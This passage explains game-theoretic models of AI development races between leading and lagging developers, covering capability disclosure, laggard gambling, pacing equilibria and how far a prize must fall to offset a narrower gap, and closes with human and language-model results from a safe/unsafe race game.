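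Similarity matters because an early start is worth most if the rival's system also turns out to be safe. If the rival's system is unsafe, the rival would have to withdraw it, and the firm would face less competition even without an early start. Two systems that are each safe with probability 0.8 are both safe 64 percent of the time if their faults are independent, and 80 percent of the time if they share every fault. Firms that build on the same open weights may move toward the second case.

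Similar technology can also lead a firm to wait for a rival to launch, because the result shows whether the firm's own system is likely to be safe. Choi and colleagues find that this can leave too few firms willing to go first when testing is imprecise. To prevent premature launches, they suggest reducing the first-mover advantage and keeping technologies from becoming too similar. An open release may reduce that advantage, if it helps customers leave the firm that launched first, while making it harder to keep technologies different.

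## What changes when a release reveals the gap

When a lagging developer publishes its model, rivals can measure the gap. Knowing the gap can change how much risk developers take, even if nobody's capability has changed.

### Disclosure in the founding model

In Armstrong and colleagues' three information cases, capabilities come from the same range and only the teams' knowledge differs, so comparing the cases isolates the effect of disclosure. With three teams and µ = 1, moving from no information to public information raises the probability of disaster from 0.67 to 0.75 if the prize is 1, and from 0.33 to 0.53 if it is 0.5.

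Teams without any information all choose the same safety level, µ/(en). Once capabilities are public, the leader knows its lead, Δ, and chooses Δ/e instead. This makes it less careful if its lead is below µ/n, which is a third here, and more careful if its lead is larger. With a prize e of 0.5, a leader that learns it is 0.1 ahead lowers its safety level from 0.67 to 0.2, while one that is 0.4 ahead raises it to 0.8. When three teams' capabilities are drawn at random, the lead is less than a third about 70 percent of the time, so disclosure makes most races more dangerous.

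AI companies can test their own models, however, so they don't start from complete ignorance. If each team already knows its own capability, the risk before disclosure is 0.75 for a prize of 1 and 0.63 for a prize of 0.5. Making all capabilities public leaves the risk unchanged for the larger prize and lowers it to 0.53 for the smaller one.

This changes when capability matters more than corner-cutting. At µ = 3, the same disclosure raises the risk from 25 to 40 percent for a prize of 1, and from 7 to 22 percent for a prize of 0.5. When teams know only their own capability, a race is dangerous mainly if every team is weak, which becomes rare very quickly as µ rises. But a race with public capabilities is dangerous if the second team is just close to the leader, which remains fairly common.

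Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more information when µ and the prize are both small, and keep it private when either is larger. They add that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to reach agreements.

### Learning that a rival is close or far behind

Emery-Xu and colleagues examine whether disclosure is still dangerous when luck affects who wins. If the two states in their model have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

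e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is here the base of natural logarithms and m is decisiveness, which is unlimited in the 2013 model.

Disclosure has opposite effects in this model, depending on the gap it reveals. A small cut in safety can decide the race if developers are close in capability, but probably can't if they are far apart. The table shows both effects, calculated from the paper's equations for a prize of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1.

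| What the two developers know | Disaster probability, m = 5 | Disaster probability, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 31% | 42% |
| They are level | 60% | 80% |
| They are 0.3 apart | 55% | 71% |
| They are 0.6 apart | 42% | 51% |
| They are 0.9 apart | 24% | 27% |

Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk with public capabilities is 52 percent at m = 5 and 66 percent at m = 10. Complete ignorance is still the safest state, as Armstrong and colleagues found.

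The results differ from those of Emery-Xu and colleagues when each developer already knows its own capability. They simulate a race with µ = 1.44 and a prize of 0.9. At these values, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent whether or not rivals' capabilities are public. If the race involves some luck, disclosure raises the risk when m is above about 6 and lowers it below that.

The turning point exists because developers respond to luck more strongly when they can see each other's capabilities. In a highly decisive race with public capabilities, the leader keeps its score just above the laggard's. More luck then sharply reduces what either can gain from a small cut in safety, so both become more careful. If capabilities are hidden, a weak developer doesn't know that its rival is too far ahead to catch, so it keeps taking risks.

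In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the 2013 warning about disclosure to two extreme assumptions, that the higher score always wins and that only the winner's precautions matter. They expect decisiveness to be high if developers can reach advanced AI by adding computing power to known algorithms, and low if nobody knows which approach will work. A laggard's release could raise decisiveness, because if the laggard comes close to the leader with a well-known method, other developers learn that the method works.

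A laggard that learns it is far behind can become less careful or more careful, depending on the size of the prize. At m = 10 and a prize of 1, a laggard that is 0.5 behind chooses a safety level of 0.13, compared with 0.20 in a level race. The overall risk is still lower than in a level race, because the leader takes more care and usually wins. With a prize of 0.5, the laggard's safety level rises from 0.40 to 0.57, because it has more to gain from a rival's safe win and less reason to take risks to win itself.

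A release that reduces the prize can therefore make it safer for a laggard to know how far behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why most states that could build nuclear weapons haven't tried. These states know they are far behind the nuclear powers, and only those with very high enmity, such as North Korea, race anyway.

Experimental evidence also gives reason not to assume that laggards give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that whether participants chose unsafe development depended on their position in the race and on what had happened earlier. Once the analysis controlled for both, participants' measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their choices. These analyses were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

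Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss historical races between states. The United States underestimated Soviet progress until the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. After the launch showed that the Soviet Union was ahead, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme higher priority. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals.

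These cases illustrate the argument but do not test it. The paper has one selected example for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (public or private). The examples also give more evidence of how fast states moved than of which precautions they dropped.

### When the loser's precautions also matter

Disclosure is less helpful if the loser can cause a disaster too. Each developer then takes less care, because its precautions determine only part of overall safety. Emery and colleagues call this moral hazard, and the later version calls it a public-good effect. In their simulations, risk rises steadily as the loser's share of responsibility for safety grows from zero to one half, whatever the developers know about each other.

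Suppose again that m = 10 and the prize is 1. If only the winner's precautions count, the risk of disaster is 76 percent when the developers are 0.2 apart in capability and 80 percent when they are level. If both developers' precautions count equally, the risk is 90 percent whether they are level or 0.2 apart. This is because the leader raises its safety level from 0.1 to 0.2 when it learns of its lead, while the laggard lowers its own by the same amount, from 0.1 to zero.

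A smaller prize weakens the moral hazard. When neither developer knows its own or its rival's capability and both would otherwise take some risk, giving the loser an equal share of responsibility lowers their safety levels by half if the prize is 1 but by a quarter if it is 0.5. With the smaller prize, each developer also benefits when its precautions make a rival's win safer.

### How long internal models stay hidden

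Visibility can be more valuable when developers can watch and respond to each other than when they choose a safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers two firms that can choose to advance only as fast as safety work allows. Each holds back because it expects its rival to start racing if the rival sees a breach. But a firm sees its rival's model only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag L.

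If full speed is 1 and a firm doing safety work advances at speed g, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) during the lag L before its rival can react. With a four-month lag and g = 0.5, the lead is two months of development at full speed. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up because neither firm can exceed full speed.

Whether this temptation ends pacing depends on the hazard rate once capabilities exceed what safety work can handle. Pacing can't last at a low hazard rate, however short the lag is, but it can last at any lag if the rate is high enough. At rates in between, pacing can last only up to a maximum lag, L*, at which secret racing and continued pacing are worth the same to a firm.

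Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 50 percent a year when it develops at full speed and shrink at 30 percent a year when its rival does. Let the discount rate be 30 percent and g be 0.5. With a constant hazard whenever the frontier is ahead of safety work, the formula in the paper gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.105 | 2 months |
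| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |

Pacing is possible at any lag when the hazard is 0.25 or higher, and at no lag when it is below 0.10. Between those values, the lag must be below a limit that is very sensitive to the hazard near 0.10, so a short lag is most valuable when the hazard is barely high enough to make the firms want to pace. Even then, a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag.

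*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. The paper assumes that an AI system creates no risk until it is deployed. If undeployed systems can also cause accidents, secret racing is dangerous before rivals can detect it.

More visibility doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. If firms learn this too slowly, a firm that stops loses ground while its rival continues, and endless racing can become an equilibrium even though both would prefer to stop.

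Faster news can also undermine an agreement to stop together, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees its rival stop. In one example, a firm believes there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. The two can still stop together if detecting that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium leads to endless racing. Below 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival would follow so quickly.

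### What a laggard's release leaves hidden

A laggard can already compare its own unreleased model with the leader's public one, so the leader, investors and governments learn more about the gap from the laggard's release than the laggard does. The leader's unreleased model remains hidden from the others. One developer may therefore know both capabilities while the other knows only its own, and none of the three information cases in the 2013 model covers this situation.

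The release also does little to make pacing easier if the leader keeps hiding its progress, because a firm considering racing in secret cares how long its own work will stay hidden. If the laggard publishes at once and the leader waits 114 days, as in the earlier example, the leader's delay determines whether pacing can last. The laggard's openness can reassure the leader, but it doesn't assure the laggard about what the leader is doing.

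The visible gap is smaller than the true gap if the leader has a better, unreleased model, and larger if the laggard has one. The table applies the 2013 model to both cases, with a prize of 0.5. In each case, the developer hiding a model knows the true gap and knows that its rival takes the visible gap to be the true one.

| True gap | Visible gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Disaster probability |
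|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | leader | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | leader | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | just under 0.5 | laggard | 50% |

When the true gap is 0.3 but looks like 0.1, the laggard thinks the race is close and cuts its safety level to 0.1. The leader knows the true gap but still has to cut its own safety level to 0.4 to stay ahead. The laggard's mistake raises the risk by 20 percentage points. With a prize of 1, this error would make no difference, because the laggard would take no precautions whatever gap it saw.

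When the true gap is 0.1 but the leader believes it is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the laggard overtakes it by choosing one just under 0.5. The risk is then 50 percent. A release that corrected the leader's mistake would raise the risk to 80 percent, because both would know how close they were.

Statements about hidden capabilities can also mislead. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief with public boasts. The United States responded by building missiles rapidly. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. An AI leader that exaggerates what its unreleased models can do could likewise make a laggard hurry, even though the claim makes the gap look wider.

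In the last table, a leader with a large hidden lead would gain by revealing it, since its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. A laggard that is closer than it looks would gain by staying quiet, since its payoff is almost 0.5 if the leader is misled and 0.1 if the leader knows the truth. In practice, AI developers often do the opposite, with leaders holding models back and laggards publishing theirs. The 2013 model leaves out several possible reasons for this, including the time a leader spends on testing before launch and the outside improvements and recruits that a laggard can gain by publishing.

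## How leaders and laggards respond to a narrowing gap over time

Developers in the Armstrong model choose a safety level once, so they can't react when the gap changes. In a longer race, a laggard that sees the leader pulling away might take bigger risks or give up. The leader might hurry to protect its lead, or slow down and let the laggard catch up. A narrower gap can therefore make one developer more careful and the other less careful.

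### When followers give up

In a patent race, firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes the prize. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can end such a race.

In the simplest case, two firms become more likely to make the discovery as they gain experience. The prize is large enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both. The firm with the head start will be the first to reach the point where it pays to continue even if its rival never quits. Once the leader gets there, the follower can only lose money by staying. The follower foresees this and quits at the outset, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

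Competition returns if the follower has a way to overtake. When research has several stages, a follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. When firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. In both cases, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the follower drops out once the leader is far enough ahead. If the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny head start is decisive again. A follower that publishes its model may reduce its chance of overtaking by surprise, because the leader sees its progress sooner.

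Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Rivals matter more when luck affects progress. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader then works harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached the same two conclusions for a race with two stages.

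Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a race of this kind in a laboratory. In each round, a player could do no research, move one step, or move two steps at more than three times the cost of one. If both players did research, each gained an extra step from the other's work. In equilibrium, a player at least two steps behind stops and the leader moves one step at a time, while level players each pay for two steps. Closing the gap therefore raises total research from one step a round to four.

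The participants broadly followed this pattern. Effort was highest when players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. Players also invested more after a round in which they had gained from each other's research.

An earlier experiment gave the theory less support. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested the model from Harris and Vickers's 1987 paper of the same name. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and wider gaps did not bring the race closer to a monopoly. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and others, in which stronger competition for customers made firms that were level invest more and laggards invest less, as the step-by-step model predicts.

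These results concern how hard firms work, not how much danger they create. If developers speed up by dropping precautions, the patent models suggest that the danger is greatest when they are evenly matched. But a follower in a patent race quits to save money, whereas a laggard that has already built a powerful system saves little by quitting and may prefer to risk using it before it is safe.

### When laggards gamble

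*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that are learning about a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge rises from level 1 to level 3, with a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. In any period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, from level 2 upwards, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that hits both states. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is again enmity.

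Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard's only version is the most powerful it can build, so deploying it is risky. If the laggard reaches level 2, it becomes a stronger competitor, but it can also deploy a version as powerful as its old one with less risk.

The table shows the model's probability that the race ends in disaster under two sets of parameter values, most of them taken from the paper. In the first row, each deployment carries an 18 percent risk of disaster for the most powerful version and 5 percent for the weaker one. In the second row, the risks are 11 and 1 percent, and each deployment is also less likely to win.

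| Enmity | What the laggard does while behind | Disaster probability with a gap | Disaster probability when level at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | waits | 9% | 19% |
| 0.9 | deploys at once | 41% | 7% |

When enmity is low, losing isn't bad enough to make a laggard gamble, and the leader uses the weaker version. If the laggard catches up, both rush to deploy the most powerful version, which doubles the risk.

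With high enmity, the laggard gambles even though each attempt has an 11 percent chance of disaster and only a 3 percent chance of winning. It accepts these odds because it will probably lose if it waits, and losing is almost as bad as a disaster. Once it catches up, it can use a version with a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster, so it no longer needs to gamble.

Stafford and colleagues prove that, when the weaker version is safe enough and some other conditions hold, whether a gap is more dangerous than a tie depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a single attempt with level-1 technology ends the race, in a win or a disaster. The gap is more dangerous if this product is above a threshold. If the product is low enough, neither state deploys anything before level 3. Laggards are most dangerous when they badly want to win and are capable enough to have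 a chance. Stafford and colleagues compare them to runners who are too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

A smaller prize never increases the risk in this model. In the second row, reducing enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 leads the laggard to wait, and the risk when there is a gap falls from 41 percent to 7 percent. An open release that narrowed this gap and shrank the prize would reduce the risk through both changes. With the numbers in the first row, narrowing the gap would instead raise the risk and counteract the effect of the smaller prize.

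Making the technology safer can increase the overall risk. If the most powerful version in the first row carried a risk of 16 percent instead of 18, both states would deploy it at once, and the overall risk with a gap would rise from 9 to 17 percent. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results reduce the risk substantially.

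Stafford and colleagues also discuss a world in which states can no longer keep secrets. Openness could calm two bitter rivals by bringing them level, but it could also make a harmless laggard capable of gambling. A laggard's open release might likewise make developers further behind capable of gambling. Stafford and colleagues suspect that more competitors would increase the risk in an open world, because each would have less hope of being the first to reach a safe version.

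### When the leader waits for the laggard

A state in *Safety Not Guaranteed* holds back because it hopes to win later with safer technology, whereas a firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, does so because its rival may then hold back too. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety work can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would end all profits.

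A firm with capability A and a rival at A′ earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βA′).

At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm gets (1 − g)β back, because the rival's progress does less damage. Slowing together therefore costs (1 − g)(α − β), while slowing alone costs (1 − g)α. These are the two cutoffs for the hazard:

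- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the risk doesn't justify even a joint slowdown, and permanent joint pacing can't hold.
- If it is between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

If the hazard grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

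Suppose g = 0.5, β = 1 and the hazard is 0.8. At α = 2 the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both equilibria are possible. At α = 1.5 they are 0.25 and 0.75, so only the pacing equilibrium is. The table shows why. Its first three rows give the growth rate of a firm's profits minus the hazard, and the last two also assume a discount rate of 1.5.

| | α = 2 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms race | 0.2 | −0.3 |
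| The leader paces while the laggard catches up | 0 | −0.25 |
| Both firms pace | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Largest gap at which a leader level with safety waits | 0.39 | no limit |
| Furthest beyond safety at which level firms pause | 0.11 | 0.24 |

In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard always develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader. This adds no danger, because only the leader's capability determines the hazard. Joint pacing starts once the firms are level, so closing the gap can make restraint possible when it wasn't before.

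The leader has to decide whether to wait for the laggard to catch up. At α = 2, waiting is worse for the leader than racing, but the joint pacing that follows is better than either. The leader therefore waits only if the gap is at most 0.39, which is small enough for the laggard to close it soon. If a unit of time is five years, the hazard is 16 percent a year and this gap is about two years of development at full speed. With a larger gap, the leader keeps racing and the laggard never catches up. In the Armstrong model, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful, whereas here it can make the leader slow down.

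At α = 1.5, waiting is better than racing from the start, so the leader waits no matter how far behind the laggard is. An open release could have this effect if it lowered α by making customers care less about who has the best model. A release that reduced profits by the same percentage at every level of capability would change nothing, as in *Racing to Ruin*. Faster safety work would also help. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs at α = 2 would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and only pacing would remain of the two equilibria.

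When rivals do more damage to each other's profits (a higher β), the firms can become able to sustain pacing, because each gains more from the other's restraint. For example, if the hazard is 0.4 and α = 2, they can sustain pacing when β = 1.5 but not when β = 1. A higher β doesn't make a leader more willing to slow down alone, because it leaves the upper cutoff unchanged.

Closing the gap doesn't guarantee restraint. At α = 2 and a hazard of 0.8, racing remains an equilibrium even between level firms, so each holds back only if it expects the other to. In the five-year example, level firms pause if their capabilities are no more than about seven months ahead of what safety work can handle. Beyond that they keep racing, because existing systems stay dangerous during a pause and safety takes too long to catch up. Restraint also requires that the firms can see each other's progress, since a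 long delay before deployment makes secret racing more tempting.

Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 patent-race experiment in which Silipo tested whether level rivals are better at cooperating. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. The pacing model has no finish line, but if firms expect one developer to win everything at some point, their restraint may break down shortly before then.

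### Mapping the outcomes by gap, prize and cost

The game of Roussel and colleagues, in which two states either pause or race, shows how the leader and the laggard can respond in opposite ways. The earlier example assumed that a disaster is worth 0. The full model makes it worth −C, where C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, relative to a safe win worth 1. The prize is W, so a safe loss is worth 1 − W. There are four possible outcomes:

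- *Safe Harmony*: both states pause, and this is the only equilibrium.
- *Preemption*: both race, and this is the only equilibrium.
- *Trust*: both would prefer a joint pause, but joint racing is an equilibrium too, so each state has to trust the other to pause.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Two thresholds for C determine which outcome occurs. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

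C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1,

and pauses even though its rival races if

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

Here s = 0.85 is the safety level of a racing state, and B is (1 − s)/σ, where σ is technological uncertainty. For a leader ahead by Δ, q is 1/(1 + exp(Δ/σ)). For the laggard, q is 1 minus the leader's value.

Both thresholds rise with q because a state facing a strong rival has more to gain from racing. As the gap narrows, the leader's q rises and the laggard's falls, so the leader becomes less willing to pause and the laggard more willing.

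Roussel and colleagues map the outcomes for W = 1 and W = 0.7, both with σ = 0.1. The next table gives the boundaries at three gaps, calculated from their formulas.

| Gap | Prize W | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | C below 1.59 | Trust | C above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 1 | C below 2.79 | Trust | C above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 1 | C below 1.35 | Subversion | C above 3.56 |
| 0 | 0.7 | C below 0.81 | Trust | C above 5.91 |
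| 0.1 | 0.7 | C below 1.65 | Trust | C above 2.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | C below 0.65 | Subversion | C above 2.19 |

Cutting the prize by 30 percent lowers C + 1 by the same percentage at every boundary, because the outcome at a given gap depends only on W/(1 + C). That ratio, the prize divided by the stake, is also the measure of enmity in the overtaking argument with separate payoffs.

With these values, the middle range is Subversion if the gap is above about 0.13 and Trust if it is below, whatever the size of the prize.

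Suppose the prize is 1 and C = 3. At a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard wins about 38 percent of the time, so the risk of disaster is just under 6 percent. If the gap narrows to 0.1, the laggard will join a pause but the leader will no longer pause alone. The risk is then either zero or 15 percent, depending on whether the states trust each other. If the prize also falls to 0.7, a joint pause is the only equilibrium.

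At a lower cost of disaster (C = 1), a prize of 0.7 produces a less regular pattern. The leader pauses alone at a gap of 0.2. At 0.1, both states race because the leader now fears losing and the laggard still isn't willing to pause, so narrowing the gap slightly makes the race more dangerous. If the gap closes completely, the states can either pause together or race.

More uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also favours pausing. For level states with a prize of 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers one boundary from 1.59 to 0.76 and the other from 8.86 to 2.16, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

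### How people and language models play

Domingos and Han had pairs of people play their game of Safe and Unsafe moves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the results. Its main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after every round. A player's risk of a setback rose with their share of Unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

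Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but found that they did not. They also expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, but people chose Unsafe about equally often at 60 and at 90 percent. An evolutionary model of the game had suggested a much stronger response to risk. At its main settings, Unsafe play falls from 98 percent of moves to 2 percent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent.

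Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations in the data, and the clearest was the opponent's last move. In the fullest regression, after a player had chosen Safe, its odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if its opponent had just chosen Unsafe. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were also about a third higher for each step it was further behind.

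The evidence on position is weaker than the title suggests. The estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out players' first moves. The same regression also implies that after a round in which both players had chosen Unsafe, falling behind made people slightly less likely to choose it again. A simpler regression with a single effect for position also links falling behind to fewer Unsafe choices, but not significantly.

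The rules may explain part of the result. An Unsafe move always earned 1.4 more than a Safe one, and only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. A player with no hope of catching up could therefore choose Unsafe every round and earn more at no risk. In a real race, however, a laggard that acted unsafely could cause a disaster without winning.

The prize was 100 in every race, so the experiment tested how people respond to their position and to risk, but not whether a smaller prize would make them more careful, or how much smaller it would have to be to offset a narrower gap.

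*Humans Are More Diverse* compares the same human data with how seven language models played the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5 and 54 for GPT-5.4-nano. For three Gemini models, it was between 73 and 83 percent.

Models with similar averages could still follow different rules. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the progress gap best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano hardly responded to position, choosing Unsafe 84 percent of the time when leading and 87 percent when last.

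GPT-5-nano's response reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, with the model choosing Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. This may be because Unsafe moves put players in the lead, so most leaders had already been taking risks.

The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than position in the race. Replacing the most cautious description of the executive with the least cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent.

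## How large a fall in the prize offsets a narrower gap

The break-even fall is the percentage by which the prize must shrink to leave developers exactly as careful as they were before the gap narrowed or a contender joined. It can be calculated from formal models of races, but most of the papers that present these models don't do so. The break-even falls below are new calculations from published formulas, and most of the starting values are invented.

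### When safety is the lead divided by the prize

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows every team's capability chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, its lead divided by the prize. If the lead narrows, the prize must fall by the same percentage to keep safety unchanged, and by a larger percentage to make the leader more careful.

Suppose a release halves the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 and cuts the prize by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6. The leader's safety drops from 0.44 to 0.33. The prize would have had to fall to 0.45 to keep safety at 0.44.

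To offset a narrower gap, the prize must fall by the same percentage as the gap, so a one-month gain by the laggard requires a larger fall when the race is close. If the leader is twelve months ahead, the prize must fall 8 percent to offset a release that brings the laggard one month closer. If the leader is three months ahead, the prize must fall 33 percent. If the laggard draws level, the prize must disappear.

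A leader that starts at total safety has a larger lead than it needs to stay there, so a smaller fall in the prize can offset a narrower gap. If its lead halves from 0.8 to 0.4 and the prize starts at 0.5, a 20 percent fall in the prize is enough to keep the leader at total safety.

Offsetting a narrower gap requires a fall in e, which is the prize (the difference in value between first and second place) divided by everything the winner would lose in a disaster. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a disaster destroys only the winnings, so e = 0.8. To halve e by making first place less valuable, a release would have to reduce the value of first place to 3.3. The prize would then shrink from 8 to 1.3, a fall of 83 percent. If the developer also has an existing business worth 10 that a disaster would destroy, the prize would have to fall by 63 percent to halve e. The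 required fall approaches 50 percent as the value at risk outside the race grows.

### When catching up costs a fixed amount

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. Economists use it to describe lobbying and research races, where the losers don't get their money back. Konrad (2002), in *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights*, solves a version with a head start, in which a rival must outspend the incumbent by more than a fixed amount to win. Konrad had dictators and managers in mind, but the same contest can describe two AI developers if the lead is measured as the amount the laggard would have to spend to match the leader.

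If the prize V is no larger than the lead Δ, nobody spends anything, because catching up would cost at least as much as winning is worth.

If V is larger, no predictable level of spending is stable. The laggard would either beat a known bid by a small margin or stay out, and the leader would then want to change its own bid. In equilibrium, both choose their spending at random. Each spends nothing with probability Δ/V. When the leader does spend, it is equally likely to choose any amount up to V − Δ, and the laggard any amount between Δ and V. Their average spending is therefore

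leader: (V − Δ)²/2V

laggard: (V² − Δ²)/2V

and the two add up to V − Δ. Total effort stays the same if the prize falls by the same absolute amount as the lead.

In the next table, a release reduces the prize from 10 to 7 and the lead from 4 to 2.

| | Prize | Lead | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Lead ÷ prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 4 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6 | 0.40 |
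| After | 7 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 | 0.29 |

Total effort falls, so by this measure the release makes the race less intense. Under s = Δ/e, with the same numbers, safety falls from 0.40 to 0.29, so the release makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because a prize of 7 is below the break-even prize of 8 in the auction but above the break-even prize of 5 under the ratio rule.

The two rules differ because catching up reduces the laggard's payoff differently in each model. In the auction, the laggard subtracts the cost of catching up from the prize. In the Armstrong model, the laggard catches up by accepting a higher chance of disaster, and the prize has value only if no disaster happens. The laggard's gain from overtaking is therefore the prize multiplied by the leader's safety level, and the leader's safety has to change in proportion when the prize does.

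In the auction, the ratio is also the probability that a player spends nothing. The release lowers this probability from 40 to 29 percent, so each developer competes more often, but it spends less on average when it does. The release therefore increases danger if any serious attempt to win is dangerous, but reduces it if danger rises steadily with effort. The reduction holds even if only the winner's effort counts, because the winner's average spending falls from 4.6 to 3.6.

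The break-even fall is a smaller percentage of a larger prize. If the lead shrinks by 2, the prize must also fall by 2, which is 20 percent of a prize of 10 but only 2 percent of a prize of 100. When the lead is small compared with the prize, the two developers together put in effort worth almost the whole prize, so a cut in the prize reduces effort almost one for one.

Konrad's contest gives both players the same prize. Siegel (2011), in *Head Starts in Contests*, describes a more general method that also covers players who value winning differently. Applied to the example, it shows how much depends on whose prize the release reduces. If the lead narrows from 4 to 2 and both prizes stay at 10, total effort rises from 6 to 8. To bring it back to 6,

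- both prizes can fall by 20 percent,
- the laggard's prize alone can fall by 14 percent, or
- the leader's prize alone can fall by 48 percent.

A 30 percent cut in the leader's prize alone leaves total effort almost unchanged, at about 8. The leader would now never spend more than 7, so with its head start of 2, its score can't exceed 9. The laggard can beat any such score by spending just over 9 for a prize worth 10, so it no longer sits out. A release that takes profits from the leader but leaves the laggard just as eager to win therefore reduces total effort much less than the fall in the leader's profits would suggest.

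Siegel also finds that, when players value the prize equally, the one with the larger head start wins more often but spends less. Its expected payoff equals its lead, as long as the lead is smaller than the prize, and the laggard's expected payoff is zero. In the example where both prizes fall, the leader's expected payoff drops from 4 to 2, but its average effort hardly changes.

### When luck helps decide the winner

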